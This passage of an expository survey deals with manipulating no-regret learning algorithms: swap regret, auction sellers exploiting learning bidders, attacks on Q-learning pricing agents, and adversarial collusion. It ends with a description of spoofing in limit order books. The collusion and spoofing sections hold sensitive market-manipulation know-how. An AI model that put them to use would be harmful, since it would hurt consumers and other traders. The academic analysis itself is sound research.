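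The attacker can still gain something until the learner's swap regret per round becomes negligible. In the game of top and bottom, suppose the attacker plays bottom in 51% of the rounds in which the learner plays right. The attacker averages 5.1 points in those rounds, 0.1 more than its Stackelberg value. The learner would have done better with left, and each of these rounds adds 0.02 to its swap regret. In this game, the attacker's total excess over its Stackelberg value is at most five times the learner's swap regret. If the learner uses Blum and Mansour's construction, this limit is about 590 points over 10,000 rounds, or 0.06 a round, again ignoring constants. The multiplier depends on the payoffs and can be much larger in other games.

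### Rules with high swap regret

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* proved a converse: for every rule that does not keep swap regret low, there is a game in which an attacker can beat its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round. The proof starts from a sequence of payoffs on which the rule has swap regret $R$ and a replacement function $\pi$ that would have gained the learner those $R$ points. It then constructs a game in which the attacker earns half of what the learner would gain from the replacement:

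$$u_A(a,b)=\tfrac12\bigl[u_L(a,\pi(b))-u_L(a,b)\bigr].$$

An attacker that commits to a fixed strategy earns at most zero in this game, because no replacement improves on a best response, but one that reproduces the bad sequence earns $R/2$.

The formula, applied to the learner's payoffs in the three-column game with right replaced by middle, gives the attacker −½ for top and right, +½ for bottom and right, and zero everywhere else. Outside the middle column, these payoffs are a quarter of the attacker's payoffs in the original game. The attack would earn the attacker about 224 points over 1,000 rounds.

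The proof tailors the game to the rule's weakness, so a rule with high swap regret may still be safe in other games. Multiplicative weights, for example, is safe in zero-sum games. The constructed game may also need $2^N$ attacker actions against a learner with $N$ actions, or 1,024 against a learner with ten.

A rule can also have high swap regret without being manipulable. If the learner always played right in the game of top and bottom, the attacker would have no reason to vary its play, since nothing it did could change the learner's behaviour. It would play bottom in every round and earn 10 points, twice its Stackelberg value. Among no-regret rules, however, the non-manipulable ones are exactly the no-swap-regret rules, as Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) state in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*.

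### Learning rules as menus

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues introduced menus, which give a geometric picture of the same result. A menu contains the long-run outcomes a rival can choose from, along with every mixture of those outcomes. Each outcome records how often each combination of actions occurred.

In the game of top and bottom, the menu of a no-swap-regret rule has four corners.

| Attacker's play | Learner's play | Attacker's average | Learner's average |
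|---|---|---|---|
| Always top | right | 0 | 1 |
| Always bottom | left | 1 | 1 |
| Half top, half bottom | left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half top, half bottom | right | 5 | 0.5 |

The attacker can reach any corner of the menu, or get as close as it likes, by repeating one mixed strategy. Every other point on the menu is a weighted average of corners, so it gives the attacker no higher payoff than the best corner does. Whatever the attacker's payoffs are, it can therefore do as well with a fixed strategy as with any other plan.

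If a rule is manipulable, its menu has corners that an attacker cannot reach with any fixed strategy. In the three-column game, the menu of a mean-based rule includes an outcome in which the players choose top and left in half the rounds and bottom and right in the other half. This outcome earns the attacker 1 point a round. The attacker cannot produce it with a fixed half-and-half mix of top and bottom, because the learner would not play left whenever the attacker plays top and right whenever the attacker plays bottom.

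Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that all no-swap-regret rules have the same menu, meaning that an attacker can achieve exactly the same long-run outcomes against any of them, even though some of the rules work very differently.

They also showed that a closed, convex set of outcomes is the menu of some learning rule if and only if it contains the result of at least one learner response to every mixed strategy of the attacker. The condition is necessary because the attacker can always repeat a mixed strategy, and the learner has to respond somehow. They therefore suggest choosing a menu first and then deriving a rule that produces it. A learner with a guess about the attacker's payoffs could start from the no-swap-regret menu and add outcomes that would benefit it if the guess is right.

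### Learners with private information

So far, the payoffs have been the same in every round. In a Bayesian game, the learner has private information, called its type, which can change from round to round. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* showed that applying a no-swap-regret rule separately to each type does not protect the learner from manipulation.

In its example, a seller sets a price of 0 or 1, and a buyer decides whether to buy without seeing the price. In each round, the item is worth 1/4 or 1/2 to the buyer with equal probability. The seller's Stackelberg value is 1/4, which it can earn by charging 1/4 on average so that the buyer always buys.

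Now suppose the buyer runs a separate learning rule for each value, and both rules learn from every round's price. The seller charges 0 for the first half of the game and 1 for the second. The high-value rule keeps buying until the end because its gains from the first half cover its losses in the second. The low-value rule stops buying after two-thirds of the game.

| | Value 1/4 | Value 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
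| Buys during | first two-thirds | whole game |
| Average price while buying | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Each rule has almost no swap regret on its own, because the average price while it was buying was no higher than the item's value. But the seller has charged the two types different average prices without ever knowing which one it faced. It earns 1/3 a round instead of 1/4. (The paper gives 3/8, but this assumes that the low-value rule keeps buying for three-quarters of the game, by which time its total from buying would be negative.)

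The buyer can protect itself by treating a complete plan, such as "buy only at the high value", as a single action. In the last third of the game, it followed this plan when it should have followed "never buy". Because of this mistake, the buyer lost 1/12 of a point per round, averaged over the whole game, and the seller gained the same amount. The paper calls the measure of such losses polytope swap regret and proves that keeping it low limits the attacker to its Stackelberg value.

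With $N$ actions and $C$ types, there are $N^C$ plans, so a learner with two actions and 20 types has more than a million. If it applied Blum and Mansour's construction to all of them, the game would have to last more than a billion rounds before the bound on its regret fell to 0.1 points a round.

The paper also covers a less demanding measure, linear swap regret, which allows only replacements that are linear functions of the learner's strategy. Low linear swap regret is necessary but not sufficient to protect the learner. In one game that the researchers found by computer search, an attacker with a Stackelberg value of 0.74 earned 0.7575 a round against a learner with low linear swap regret.

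*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of regret for Bayesian games and for games with several moves in sequence, such as poker. Keeping this regret low is both necessary and sufficient to leave a rival nothing to gain from manipulation. In these games, the learner's behaviour doesn't always reveal which plans it was mixing. For example, a buyer that buys half the time, whether its value for the item is high or low, might be alternating between "always buy" and "never buy", or between "buy only at the high value" and "buy only at the low value".

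Profile swap regret depends only on the average pattern of joint play. To calculate it, we divide this pattern into parts, each pairing one attacker strategy with one learner strategy, and add up what the learner could have gained by best-responding in each part. The pattern can be divided in many ways, and profile swap regret is the smallest total among them. If that total is zero, the learner was already best-responding in every part. The attacker could then have obtained any part by committing to a fixed strategy, so it gained nothing from manipulation.

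Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also designed an efficient learning rule that keeps the attacker's total gain over its Stackelberg value to the order of $\sqrt{dT}$, where $d$ is the dimension of the game. This dimension is far smaller than the number of plans when there are many types. Calculating the profile swap regret of a given record of play is NP-hard. The rule avoids this calculation by moving the average pattern towards the set of patterns with zero regret, without measuring how much regret remains.

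The learner has to observe the attacker's actual moves. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that a learner that sees only how much each of its options would have earned is non-manipulable if and only if it has low polytope swap regret. A learner that knows less about its rival's moves therefore has to meet a stricter standard.

### Several learners facing one attacker

The owner of an online marketplace may try to profit from many sellers, each with its own learning rule. Collina and colleagues showed that learning rules can be non-manipulable individually but manipulable together.

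In their example, an attacker and two learners each choose 0 or 1. A learner scores a point by matching the attacker, and the attacker scores a point when the learners differ. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's construction with multiplicative weights. If the attacker alternates between 0 and 1, each learner keeps choosing 0 and 1 with nearly equal probability. The learners choose independently, so they differ about half the time.

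No fixed strategy does as well for the attacker. If it chooses 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, it will sometimes play one noticeably more often by chance. Both learners see the same history, so they lean towards the same action and differ less often. If the attacker deliberately favours one action, the learners lean even further.

The advantage is small. The proof guarantees only about 0.000006 points a round, although a rough calculation with the example's learning rate suggests the true figure is closer to 0.015. The attacker also earns less than its Stackelberg value, which is 1 here because that benchmark breaks the learners' ties in the attacker's favour. The example therefore shows that the attacker can gain by varying its play, but it doesn't show that the attacker can beat the best commitment.

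Collina and colleagues also constructed rules that protect the learners jointly. The learners aim for outcomes that the attacker could reach by repeating one mixed strategy while the learners play a Nash equilibrium among themselves. In each round, they calculate how far the record of play is from such outcomes. Each learner then plays its part in a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game, in which the learners keep their own payoffs and the attacker is rewarded for increasing that distance.

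After $T$ rounds, the average pattern of play is within $\sqrt{2/T}$ of the target set, which is 0.01 after 20,000 rounds. With a further adjustment, the attacker can reach every outcome in the set with a fixed strategy, so it has no reason to vary its play.

The learners must know one another's payoffs but not the attacker's. They don't have to share private random numbers, because they all calculate the same equilibrium from the attacker's past moves. If a learner's results suggest that another has abandoned the scheme, it switches permanently to a version of Blum and Mansour's rule. The learner still has low swap regret, but the group no longer has joint protection.

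Finding a Nash equilibrium in every round takes a lot of computation. Collina and colleagues proved that no efficient no-regret rules are jointly non-manipulable in all games if, as most computer scientists believe, approximate Nash equilibria cannot be computed efficiently. They constructed games in which the attacker can choose to earn exactly what one of the learners would gain by switching to a particular action, so the attacker has nothing to gain only when the learners are at a Nash equilibrium. Rules that are jointly non-manipulable in all games could therefore be used to find approximate Nash equilibria. The result concerns the hardest games, and efficient rules do exist for some auctions.

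### What the guarantee leaves out

A no-swap-regret rule takes time to protect the learner. In the game of top and bottom, the bound on the attacker's extra gain is 0.06 points a round over 10,000 rounds, but 0.59 over 100. The definition requires only that swap regret per round goes to zero, however slowly. A rule whose total swap regret grew as $T/\ln T$ would qualify, but its swap regret would still be 0.07 points a round after a million rounds.

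Like external regret, swap regret ignores how the attacker would have reacted to different play. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of policy regret for repeated games.

Limiting the attacker's gain does not ensure a good result for the learner. In the game of top and bottom, the item the attacker prefers on the menu gives the learner an average of half a point a round, the lowest on the menu. The learner could have guaranteed the same average by tossing a coin every round.

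If the learner knew the attacker's payoffs, it could do slightly better by allowing the attacker more than its Stackelberg value. For example, it could play right 45% of the time and left 55% for as long as the attacker plays bottom, and switch permanently to a no-swap-regret rule if the attacker ever plays top. In a long game, the attacker does best to keep playing bottom, which earns it 5.05 points a round instead of 5 and earns the learner 0.55 instead of 0.5. The learner's regret is high because left would have earned it 1 point in every round. But if it had always played left, the attacker would have earned only 1 point a round and had a reason to change its strategy.

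A learner usually doesn't know its rival's payoffs so precisely. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) study a learner that knows only how likely each possible set of payoffs is. They look for the rule that earns the learner the most against a rival that responds optimally to it, whether or not the rival also gains.

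## How do buyers and sellers exploit each other's learning?

When a user opens a web page, an auction often decides which ad appears. An advertiser may enter millions of these auctions, so it leaves the bidding to software that learns from past results. The platform sets the rules, including the reserve price, the lowest bid it accepts. Kumar, Schneider and Sivan (2024), in *Strategically-Robust Learning Algorithms for Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, point out that platforms often know in detail how the bidding software works and may even have designed it.

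### Rewarding a buyer, then overcharging it

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) asked how much a seller can earn from a buyer with a mean-based rule, which nearly always plays the action with the highest total past payoff. In their model, the seller offers a single buyer one item per round. The buyer's value for the item is drawn at random each round and known only to the buyer, who keeps a separate set of running totals for each possible value.

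In one example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half of the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter. The seller earns an average of 1/4 a round by fixing the price at 1/4, 1/2 or 1, and no other fixed price earns more. This maximum is the monopoly revenue, which is the seller's Stackelberg value in this game.

The seller can earn more with the scheme from the earlier two-value example. The buyer has to bid 1 to get the item, which the seller gives away in the first half of the game and charges 1 for in the second.

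| Buyer's value | Share of rounds | Gain per purchase, first half | Loss per purchase, second half | Buys until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | two-thirds of the way through |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | the end |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | the end |

The buyer pays 1 in every round between the halfway point and the two-thirds point, and in half of the rounds after that. The seller therefore averages 1/3 a round.

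The buyer averages a surplus of 1/8 a round. It would have averaged 1/4 at a fixed price of 1/4, the same 1/8 at a fixed price of 1/2, and nothing at a fixed price of 1. Whether the scheme harms the buyer therefore depends on which price the seller would otherwise have charged.

The item is worth an average of 1/2 per round to the buyer, and the seller can get almost all of that value by offering more bids to choose from. Each bid is cheap at first and expensive later. The seller times these changes so that the buyer buys in every round and ends with almost no surplus, however much it values the item. The same schedule works for any distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know how often each value occurs.

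*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several mean-based buyers. This is harder because, to capture the full value of the trade, the seller must ensure that the item nearly always goes to the buyer who values it most, even while giving it away.

### Buyers that never bid above their value

These schemes require the buyer to bid far above what the item is worth to it. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so a buyer can safely rule out such bids. The seller can still beat the monopoly revenue by lowering the reserve price over time.

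In the same example, suppose the reserve is 1/2 for the first third of the game and 1/4 after that.

| Buyer's value | Buyer's bids | Average payment per round at this value |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 throughout, winning only after the first third | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 for the first third, then 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 throughout | 1/2 |

The seller averages 7/24 (about 0.29) a round. Most of the gain comes from the buyer's slow response when the item is worth 1 to it. A bid of 1/2 earns the buyer 1/2 in every round, while a bid of 1/4 would earn it 3/4 a round, but only in the last two-thirds of the game. The total earnings from the two bids don't become equal until the end, so the buyer keeps paying twice as much as it needs to.

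Braverman and colleagues describe the seller's limit with a set of inequalities. Let $x_j$ be the share of rounds with value $v_j$ in which the buyer gets the item, and $u_j$ its average surplus in those rounds. If a no-regret buyer never overbids, then for every pair of values $v_i > v_j$,

$$u_i \ge (v_i - v_j)\,x_j.$$

A fixed price would leave a buyer with value $v_i$ at least $(v_i-v_j)x_j + u_j$, because the buyer could always act as if it had the lower value $v_j$. In the example, this would give the buyer 2/3 a round when the item is worth 1, but the falling reserve leaves it only 1/2. The item is worth 1 in a quarter of the rounds, so this difference of 1/6 accounts for the seller's entire gain of 1/24 over the monopoly revenue.

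A buyer can close this gap by also comparing its results with how it would have played at each lower value. In the scheme with free items, a buyer with a value of 1/2 would notice that it could have done better by stopping when its rule for a value of 1/4 would have stopped. Braverman and colleagues turned this comparison, a form of swap regret, into a learning rule that limits the seller to the monopoly revenue in the long run.

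But this rule learns slowly when the buyer's value can be any number between 0 and 1. Kumar and colleagues calculate that its regret then grows as $T^{7/8}$. Ignoring constants, its average regret over a million rounds is 0.18 per round, compared with 0.001 for a rule whose regret grows as $\sqrt T$.

### Discovering a buyer's fixed value

A seller cannot learn much about an individual buyer whose value changes at random every round. If the value stays the same, the buyer's own learning can reveal it. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) demonstrates this with an attack on EXP3, the version of multiplicative weights that learns only from the results of the bids it makes.

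Suppose an item is always worth 0.2 to the buyer or always worth 0.4, and the seller thinks the lower value has a 60% chance. In each round, the buyer either bids low and gets nothing or bids high and gets the item at the reserve price. The seller's best fixed price is 0.2, which earns 0.2 a round, compared with an average of 0.16 at a price of 0.4.

The seller can do better in two phases:

1. **Probing.** The seller sets the price at 0.3. A high bid now gains the buyer 0.1 if its value is 0.4 and loses 0.1 if its value is 0.2, so the buyer soon favours high bids in the first case and low bids in the second.
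2. **Extraction.** The seller works out the buyer's value from these bids and sets the price just below it for the rest of the game.

As the game gets longer, the seller's average approaches 0.28. A buyer who values the item at 0.4 loses nearly all of the 0.2 per round it would have kept at the best fixed price.

The buyer's regret guarantee helps the seller. Suppose it limits the buyer's total regret to 2,000 over a million rounds. Each wrong bid during probing adds 0.1 to that regret, so the buyer makes at most 20,000 of them on average. After 50,000 rounds, a buyer with the higher value will have bid high at least 60% of the time on average, and a buyer with the lower value at most 40%. Bidding high in every round up to then would have lost the lower-value buyer 5,000 points, but the seller can cancel this deficit by giving the item away for 25,000 rounds.

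Okumura proves that every no-regret rule, including no-swap-regret rules, is vulnerable to attacks of this kind. No-swap-regret rules still limit the seller to its Stackelberg value. But the seller can learn the buyer's value by probing, and its Stackelberg value is then nearly the whole value of the item. A buyer that tests each bid for a while and then commits to the best one is also vulnerable, because the seller can raise the price after the buyer commits.

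Okumura's defence combines a test with a threat to leave:

1. The buyer tries every bid equally often, whatever its value, and records how often it wins and how much it pays.
2. It repeats the bid that earned it the most and keeps checking the results against the record.
3. If the results differ from the record by more than chance would explain, it stops buying permanently.

The seller learns nothing about the buyer's value from the first step, and afterwards it can't change its terms much without losing the buyer. It therefore does best to start with the terms it would choose if it could never adjust them. In the example, that is a price of 0.2, so a buyer with a value of 0.4 keeps its surplus of 0.2 a round in the long run.

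If the seller's terms are stable, this version of the defence has regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. A more elaborate version, which keeps learning in the second step, reduces this to $\sqrt T$. Both assume that an adaptive seller knows about the threat and wants to maximise revenue. If a seller changed its prices for some other reason, such as a shift in demand, the buyer could leave a market that was still profitable.

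### Refusing good prices

A buyer can also exploit a seller that is learning what to charge. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) consider a seller that repeatedly offers one buyer a price to accept or reject. They note that a significant share of ad exchange auctions have only one bidder, so the reserve price acts as the seller's offered price.

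Suppose the item is always worth 0.8 to the buyer, but the buyer refuses every price above 0.1. A seller using a no-regret algorithm learns that higher prices earn nothing and settles near 0.1. The seller's regret is low because no other fixed price would have earned more, given the same refusals. The buyer gives up some purchases at the start and then gains about 0.7 a round.

Amin and colleagues therefore measure the seller's strategic regret. This is the gap between the seller's revenue and what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer, one that accepts any price below its value. How low a seller can keep this regret depends on the buyer's patience. If the buyer multiplies its surplus in round $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, its effective horizon is

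$$T_\gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}.$$

In a long game, the horizon is 10 rounds with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 rounds with $\gamma = 0.99$. Advertisers are often impatient because some ads, such as those for a new film, quickly lose their value.

When the buyer's value is fixed, the seller can protect itself by starting at a price of 1, cutting it by a small percentage after each refusal and never raising it. For a game of a million rounds, the recommended cut is about 0.1%. A buyer who refuses loses that round's whole surplus and makes later purchases only slightly cheaper, so an impatient buyer soon starts to accept. The next table shows roughly when a buyer with a value of 0.5 would start accepting.

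| Buyer's discount factor $\gamma$ | Effective horizon | Price at which it starts buying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 0.496 |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 0.455 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 1,000,000 rounds | 0.0005 |

The fully patient buyer refuses about 7,600 offers and then gets the item almost free for the rest of the game.

For a buyer with value $v$, Amin and colleagues prove that the seller's strategic regret is at most

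$$\sqrt T\left(4vT_\gamma + 2v\ln\frac1v\right)+v.$$

With a horizon of 100, this allows a loss of 0.2 a round, though the seller in the table loses only about 0.045.

If the buyer's value varies, the seller can separate testing from selling. It divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the last. In each phase, it offers every price on its list for a set number of rounds, then charges the most profitable one for the rest of the phase. The buyer has no reason to lie during the selling rounds, because the seller ignores those rounds when it sets later prices. By lying during the tests, the buyer gives up surplus immediately and gets lower prices only later, when an impatient buyer cares less about them.

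The seller's regret under this method is of the order of $T^{\alpha}+T_\gamma^{1/\alpha}$, up to logarithmic factors. The seller chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and a higher value means more testing. With a horizon $T_\gamma$ of 1,000 and a game of $T$ = 1,000,000 rounds, $\alpha \approx 0.71$ makes each term about 17,500, or roughly 0.02 per round, before constants. The guarantee also requires that small changes in price only slightly affect how often the buyer's value exceeds the price.

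Neither method works against a fully patient buyer. Amin and colleagues prove that for any algorithm the seller uses, some buyer can cause the seller strategic regret of at least $T_\gamma/12$. Without discounting, that is at least 0.08 per round, however long the game lasts. A seller that meets a new buyer every round avoids the problem, because no buyer gains from the prices that later buyers pay.

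### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the attacker may be another bidder that wants to win the item cheaply. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, found that if the learner's value for the item is fixed and public, the attacker can't earn more than its Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner in the long run. They also found that if the learner's value is private and changes every round, the attacker can earn far more than that in some auctions.

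Kumar and colleagues looked for a simple rule that would protect a buyer from the seller. Their buyer uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts its strategy in the direction that would have raised its last payoff. The strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each possible bid, and the buyer makes its higher bids when its value is higher. After each adjustment, the buyer must bring the probabilities back into the permitted range, and how it does this determines whether the seller can exploit it.

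In a simplified case, the buyer adjusts only its probability of bidding high, in steps of 0.005. Conditions favour high bids for 1,000 rounds and then low bids. A "lazy" version of the rule adds up all its past steps, reaching a total of 5, and treats any total above 1 as a probability of 1. When conditions change, it needs 800 rounds to bring the total back down to 1. An "agile" version cuts the probability back to 1 after every step, so it starts to adapt at once and stops bidding high after 200 rounds.

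The lazy version is mean-based, and a falling reserve price can exploit it. Kumar and colleagues proved that against the agile version, the seller's total revenue exceeds the monopoly revenue by at most order $\sqrt T$. The buyer's regret is also of order $\sqrt T$, so the agile version protects the buyer without slowing its learning much, unlike Braverman and colleagues' rule.

Gradient ascent turned out to be only one of many rules that work. In 2026, two groups independently found that almost any no-regret rule can protect the buyer if it receives the right feedback. A case with a single positive bid $b$ shows why. Suppose the buyer bids $b$ whenever its value is above a threshold $w$, which happens with probability $q$. If it lowered the threshold slightly, it would win a few more items worth about $w$ and pay $b$ for each, so the marginal benefit of bidding more often is $w-b$. The learning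 rule treats this marginal benefit as if it applied to all of the buyer's bids. By this measure, the gain from never bidding would be

$$q(b-w) = qb - qw.$$

When the bid wins, $qb$ is the seller's revenue, and $qw$ is what the seller would have earned at a fixed price of $w$. The fixed-price revenue is never more than the monopoly revenue. So if the rule keeps its regret on these marginal payoffs low, the seller's total revenue can exceed the monopoly revenue by at most that regret.

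Ordinary regret doesn't provide this protection because it counts the buyer's full surplus, so large gains when the buyer's value is high can hide losses when its value is close to the threshold. In *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026) constructed a case in which the buyer's regret is negative but the seller still earns more than the monopoly revenue by a constant amount per round.

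Multiplicative weights, one of the rules that Braverman and colleagues showed how to exploit, becomes safe with the new feedback. With $K$ possible positive bids, the bounds on the buyer's regret and the seller's extra revenue are both of order $\sqrt{T\log K}$, compared with $\sqrt{TK}$ for gradient ascent. For 100 bids, this makes the bounds smaller by a factor of nearly five, ignoring constants. Cai, Luo and colleagues also covered buyers that don't know how their values are distributed and estimate the distribution as they go. These buyers deliberately err on the low side, which prevents overestimates from raising the limit on the seller's revenue.

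*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) proves a similar result for several bidders. If they all use rules with this feedback, the seller can't beat the best one-round auction by more than the sum of their regrets, even if it changes the auction format every round. In each format, a higher bid must never reduce a bidder's chance of winning, and a bid of zero must cost nothing. The scheme with free items meets both conditions.

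Zhao's result assumes that bidders know the distribution of their own values and see what every possible bid would have won and cost. It also depends on each bidder's value changing from round to round. A bidder with a fixed value could still reveal that value as it learns, because Okumura's theorem covers every no-regret rule.

### Evidence from real auctions

These results are theorems about simplified auctions, and the evidence from real markets is much less direct. Hartline (2026) writes in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* that there is a lot of evidence that regular bidders in frequent auctions, such as online ad auctions, do not play the equilibrium of a single auction. Braverman and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Microsoft's search engine Bing, in which Nekipelov and colleagues found that most advertisers' bids were consistent with no-regret learning. That finding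 is limited because the test checks only whether some value per click would give the advertiser low regret, and it doesn't establish that the bidders used mean-based rules.

The evidence that sellers exploit learning bidders is anecdotal. According to Braverman and colleagues, reserve prices in search auctions with a single bidder seem to change over time, and search engines generally don't publish how they set these prices. Platforms might change reserve prices for many reasons, so this indicates only that they have the means to exploit learning bidders.

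The evidence that buyers behave strategically is somewhat better. Amin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky, who found that advertisers bid strategically in search auctions and that this reduced the seller's revenue. This finding supports the view that buyers think beyond the current auction, but not the claim that they refuse good prices to mislead a seller's learning algorithm.

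## Can pricing and trading algorithms be exploited by competitors?

Many online sellers use software that sets prices in response to their rivals' prices. A rival that understands the software can set its own prices to influence the software's. *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets* (Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye, 2023) describes a case from 2011 in which two programs drove the price of a book on Amazon to $23,698,655.93. One of them always charged 1.270589 times the other's price. A rival that knew this rule could have charged the most that customers would pay and still made every sale, because the program would have charged 27% more.

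### Mapping a competitor's reactions

Rocher and colleagues tested whether an attacker could learn how more sophisticated software reacts and exploit those reactions. In their simulated market, two firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make. At every step, both firms see the current prices and choose new ones from 25 options between 0 and 1.

The competitor was one of three pricing agents from earlier research, each of which had learned to set prices by Q-learning against a similar agent. Rocher and colleagues then froze the competitor's policy and replaced its training partner with the attacker. The competitor still based its next price on both firms' current prices, but it no longer learned from its profits. The results therefore don't show how well the attack would work on a competitor that was still learning.

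The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker varies its price and records how the competitor responds to each of the 625 possible pairs of prices. When it has nothing new to try at the current pair, it takes the shortest known route to one it hasn't explored.
2. It draws a map of the market, in which each pair of prices leads to 25 others, one for each price the attacker could set next.
3. It searches the map for the loop of price pairs with the highest average profit. The competitor always reacts to the same pair in the same way, so no other plan can do better in the long run.
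4. It steers prices to this loop and repeats it.

This is the method described earlier of planning over a rival's memory, where the memory is the two current prices. The table shows average profits per step.

| Competitor's designers | How customers choose | Attacker's profit | Competitor's profit | Maximum steps to complete the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | Everyone buys from the cheaper firm | 0.600 | 0.000 | 1,753 |
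| Klein | The cheaper firm makes every sale, but fewer people buy at higher prices | 0.243 | 0.000 | 1,464 |
| Calvano and colleagues | The cheaper firm sells more, but not everything | 0.363 | 0.229 | 1,562 |

In the first market, the attacker charges 0.60 and the competitor charges 0.80. The competitor could win every customer by charging slightly less than 0.60, but its frozen policy never does. If the competitor always best-responded, the attacker could average a profit of only about 0.37 by committing to a mix of finely spaced prices. The attacker earns the rest of its profit because the competitor fails to undercut it.

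The attacker's gain can come from customers or from the competitor. When two copies of Tesauro and Kephart's agent compete, they earn almost nothing, so the competitor has little to lose and the attacker's profit comes from customers. Two copies of Klein's agent earn 0.091 each, and the competitor loses all of this when attacked.

Exploration could be quick in a real market. Rocher and colleagues cite evidence that some Amazon sellers change prices hundreds or thousands of times a day. At 1,000 changes a day, the attacker would complete its map in less than two days. It might lose money while exploring, but it could limit its losses by doing so at night, when few people buy.

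More competitors make the search harder. With three firms, the map has 15,625 combinations of prices instead of 625, and finding the best loop can take up to 625 times as long. The attacker still earned between 0.238 and 0.280 against two frozen competitors.

### Retraining the competitor

A firm whose profits suddenly collapse will probably change its software. Rocher and colleagues simulated an arms race in which the competitor repeatedly retrained against the attacker, and the attacker mapped each new policy and attacked again. Each cell gives the attacker's profit first and the competitor's second.

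| Competitor's designers | First attack | After retraining | Second attack | Sixth attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | 0.60, 0.00 | 0.05, 0.01 | 0.38, 0.02 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Klein | 0.24, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.00 | 0.08, 0.00 |
| Calvano and colleagues | 0.36, 0.23 | 0.32, 0.36 | 0.34, 0.24 | 0.27, 0.38 |

In the market with Klein's agent, the firm that had adapted most recently took all the profit. The attacker's policy is also fixed once it has found its loop, so the competitor can learn to exploit it in turn.

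Rocher and colleagues conclude that profits fall as the arms race continues. Profits clearly fell in the first two markets, but in the third, the firms' combined profit was higher after the sixth attack (0.65) than after the first (0.59).

These figures exclude the competitor's losses while it retrains. At 1,000 price changes a day, the three agents' original training would take 20 days (20,000 steps), 27 years (10 million steps) and up to almost three years (a million steps). A firm could retrain faster in a simulation, but it would first need an accurate model of the attacker.

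### Adversarial collusion

The attacker can avoid an arms race by giving the competitor a reason to keep its software. Rocher and colleagues call this adversarial collusion. Among the loops that split profit equally between the two firms, the attacker looks for the one with the highest combined profit. It estimates the competitor's profit from its own. If the firms have the same costs and customers treat them alike, then at any pair of prices the competitor earns what the attacker would earn with the prices swapped.

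They also tested a compromise in which the attacker again maximises its own profit but keeps the competitor's profit within 0.04 of its pre-attack level.

| Competitor's designers | Attacker maximises its own profit | Competitor's profit stays stable | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart | 0.600, 0.000 | 0.600, 0.000 | 0.300, 0.300 |
| Klein | 0.243, 0.000 | 0.186, 0.062 | 0.091, 0.091 |
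| Calvano and colleagues | 0.363, 0.229 | 0.360, 0.242 | 0.255, 0.255 |

Sharing profits equally costs the attacker between 30% and 63% of its profit, so it is worthwhile only if the competitor would otherwise intervene fairly soon. The compromise costs the attacker much less, but the competitor might notice that its rival earns far more. Rocher and colleagues expect equal shares to last longer, although they didn't test how a firm's managers would react to either arrangement.

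Customers lose in every case. In one example where hotel rooms cost €50 to provide, both hotels charge €83 under adversarial collusion, and 16 of every 100 potential guests don't book. Customers don't necessarily pay more when the attacker shares the profit with its rival instead of keeping it all. In the market with Tesauro and Kephart's agent, the price is the same either way, and in the market with Klein's agent, sharing halves it.

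Two copies of Klein's agent, or two of Calvano and colleagues' agent, together earn about as much as the firms do under adversarial collusion. The advantage of the attack in these markets is that one firm can bring about the high prices alone, without persuading its competitor to use the same software.

Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, found that agents with different settings, such as the learning rate, rarely reached prices that were profitable for all of them. Earlier experiments on algorithmic collusion had usually given every agent the same settings. Grondin and colleagues then built on the idea of adversarial collusion by giving an agent two objectives and having it model the other agents' behaviour. They report that high prices then depended less on the choice of settings.

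### False orders in financial markets

Trading algorithms react to other traders' orders as well as to prices. Most exchanges keep a limit order book, a list of unaccepted offers to buy or sell at stated prices. The highest offer to buy is the best bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the best ask. Many traders use the book to predict prices, because a large number of buy orders suggests that the price will rise.

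Spoofing exploits these predictions. A spoofer first buys some of the asset, then places large buy orders slightly below the best bid. Other traders see strong demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer sells to them at the higher price and cancels its false orders before anyone can accept them.

Some traders apply a fixed formula to the current book. One common type of formula measures the imbalance between the volume of buy orders, $V_b$, and the volume of sell orders, $V_a$:

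$$I=\frac{V_b-V_a}{V_b+V_a}.$$

If there are 100 units on each side, the imbalance is 0. A false order to buy 200 more units raises it to 0.5, and it returns to 0 as soon as the spoofer cancels.

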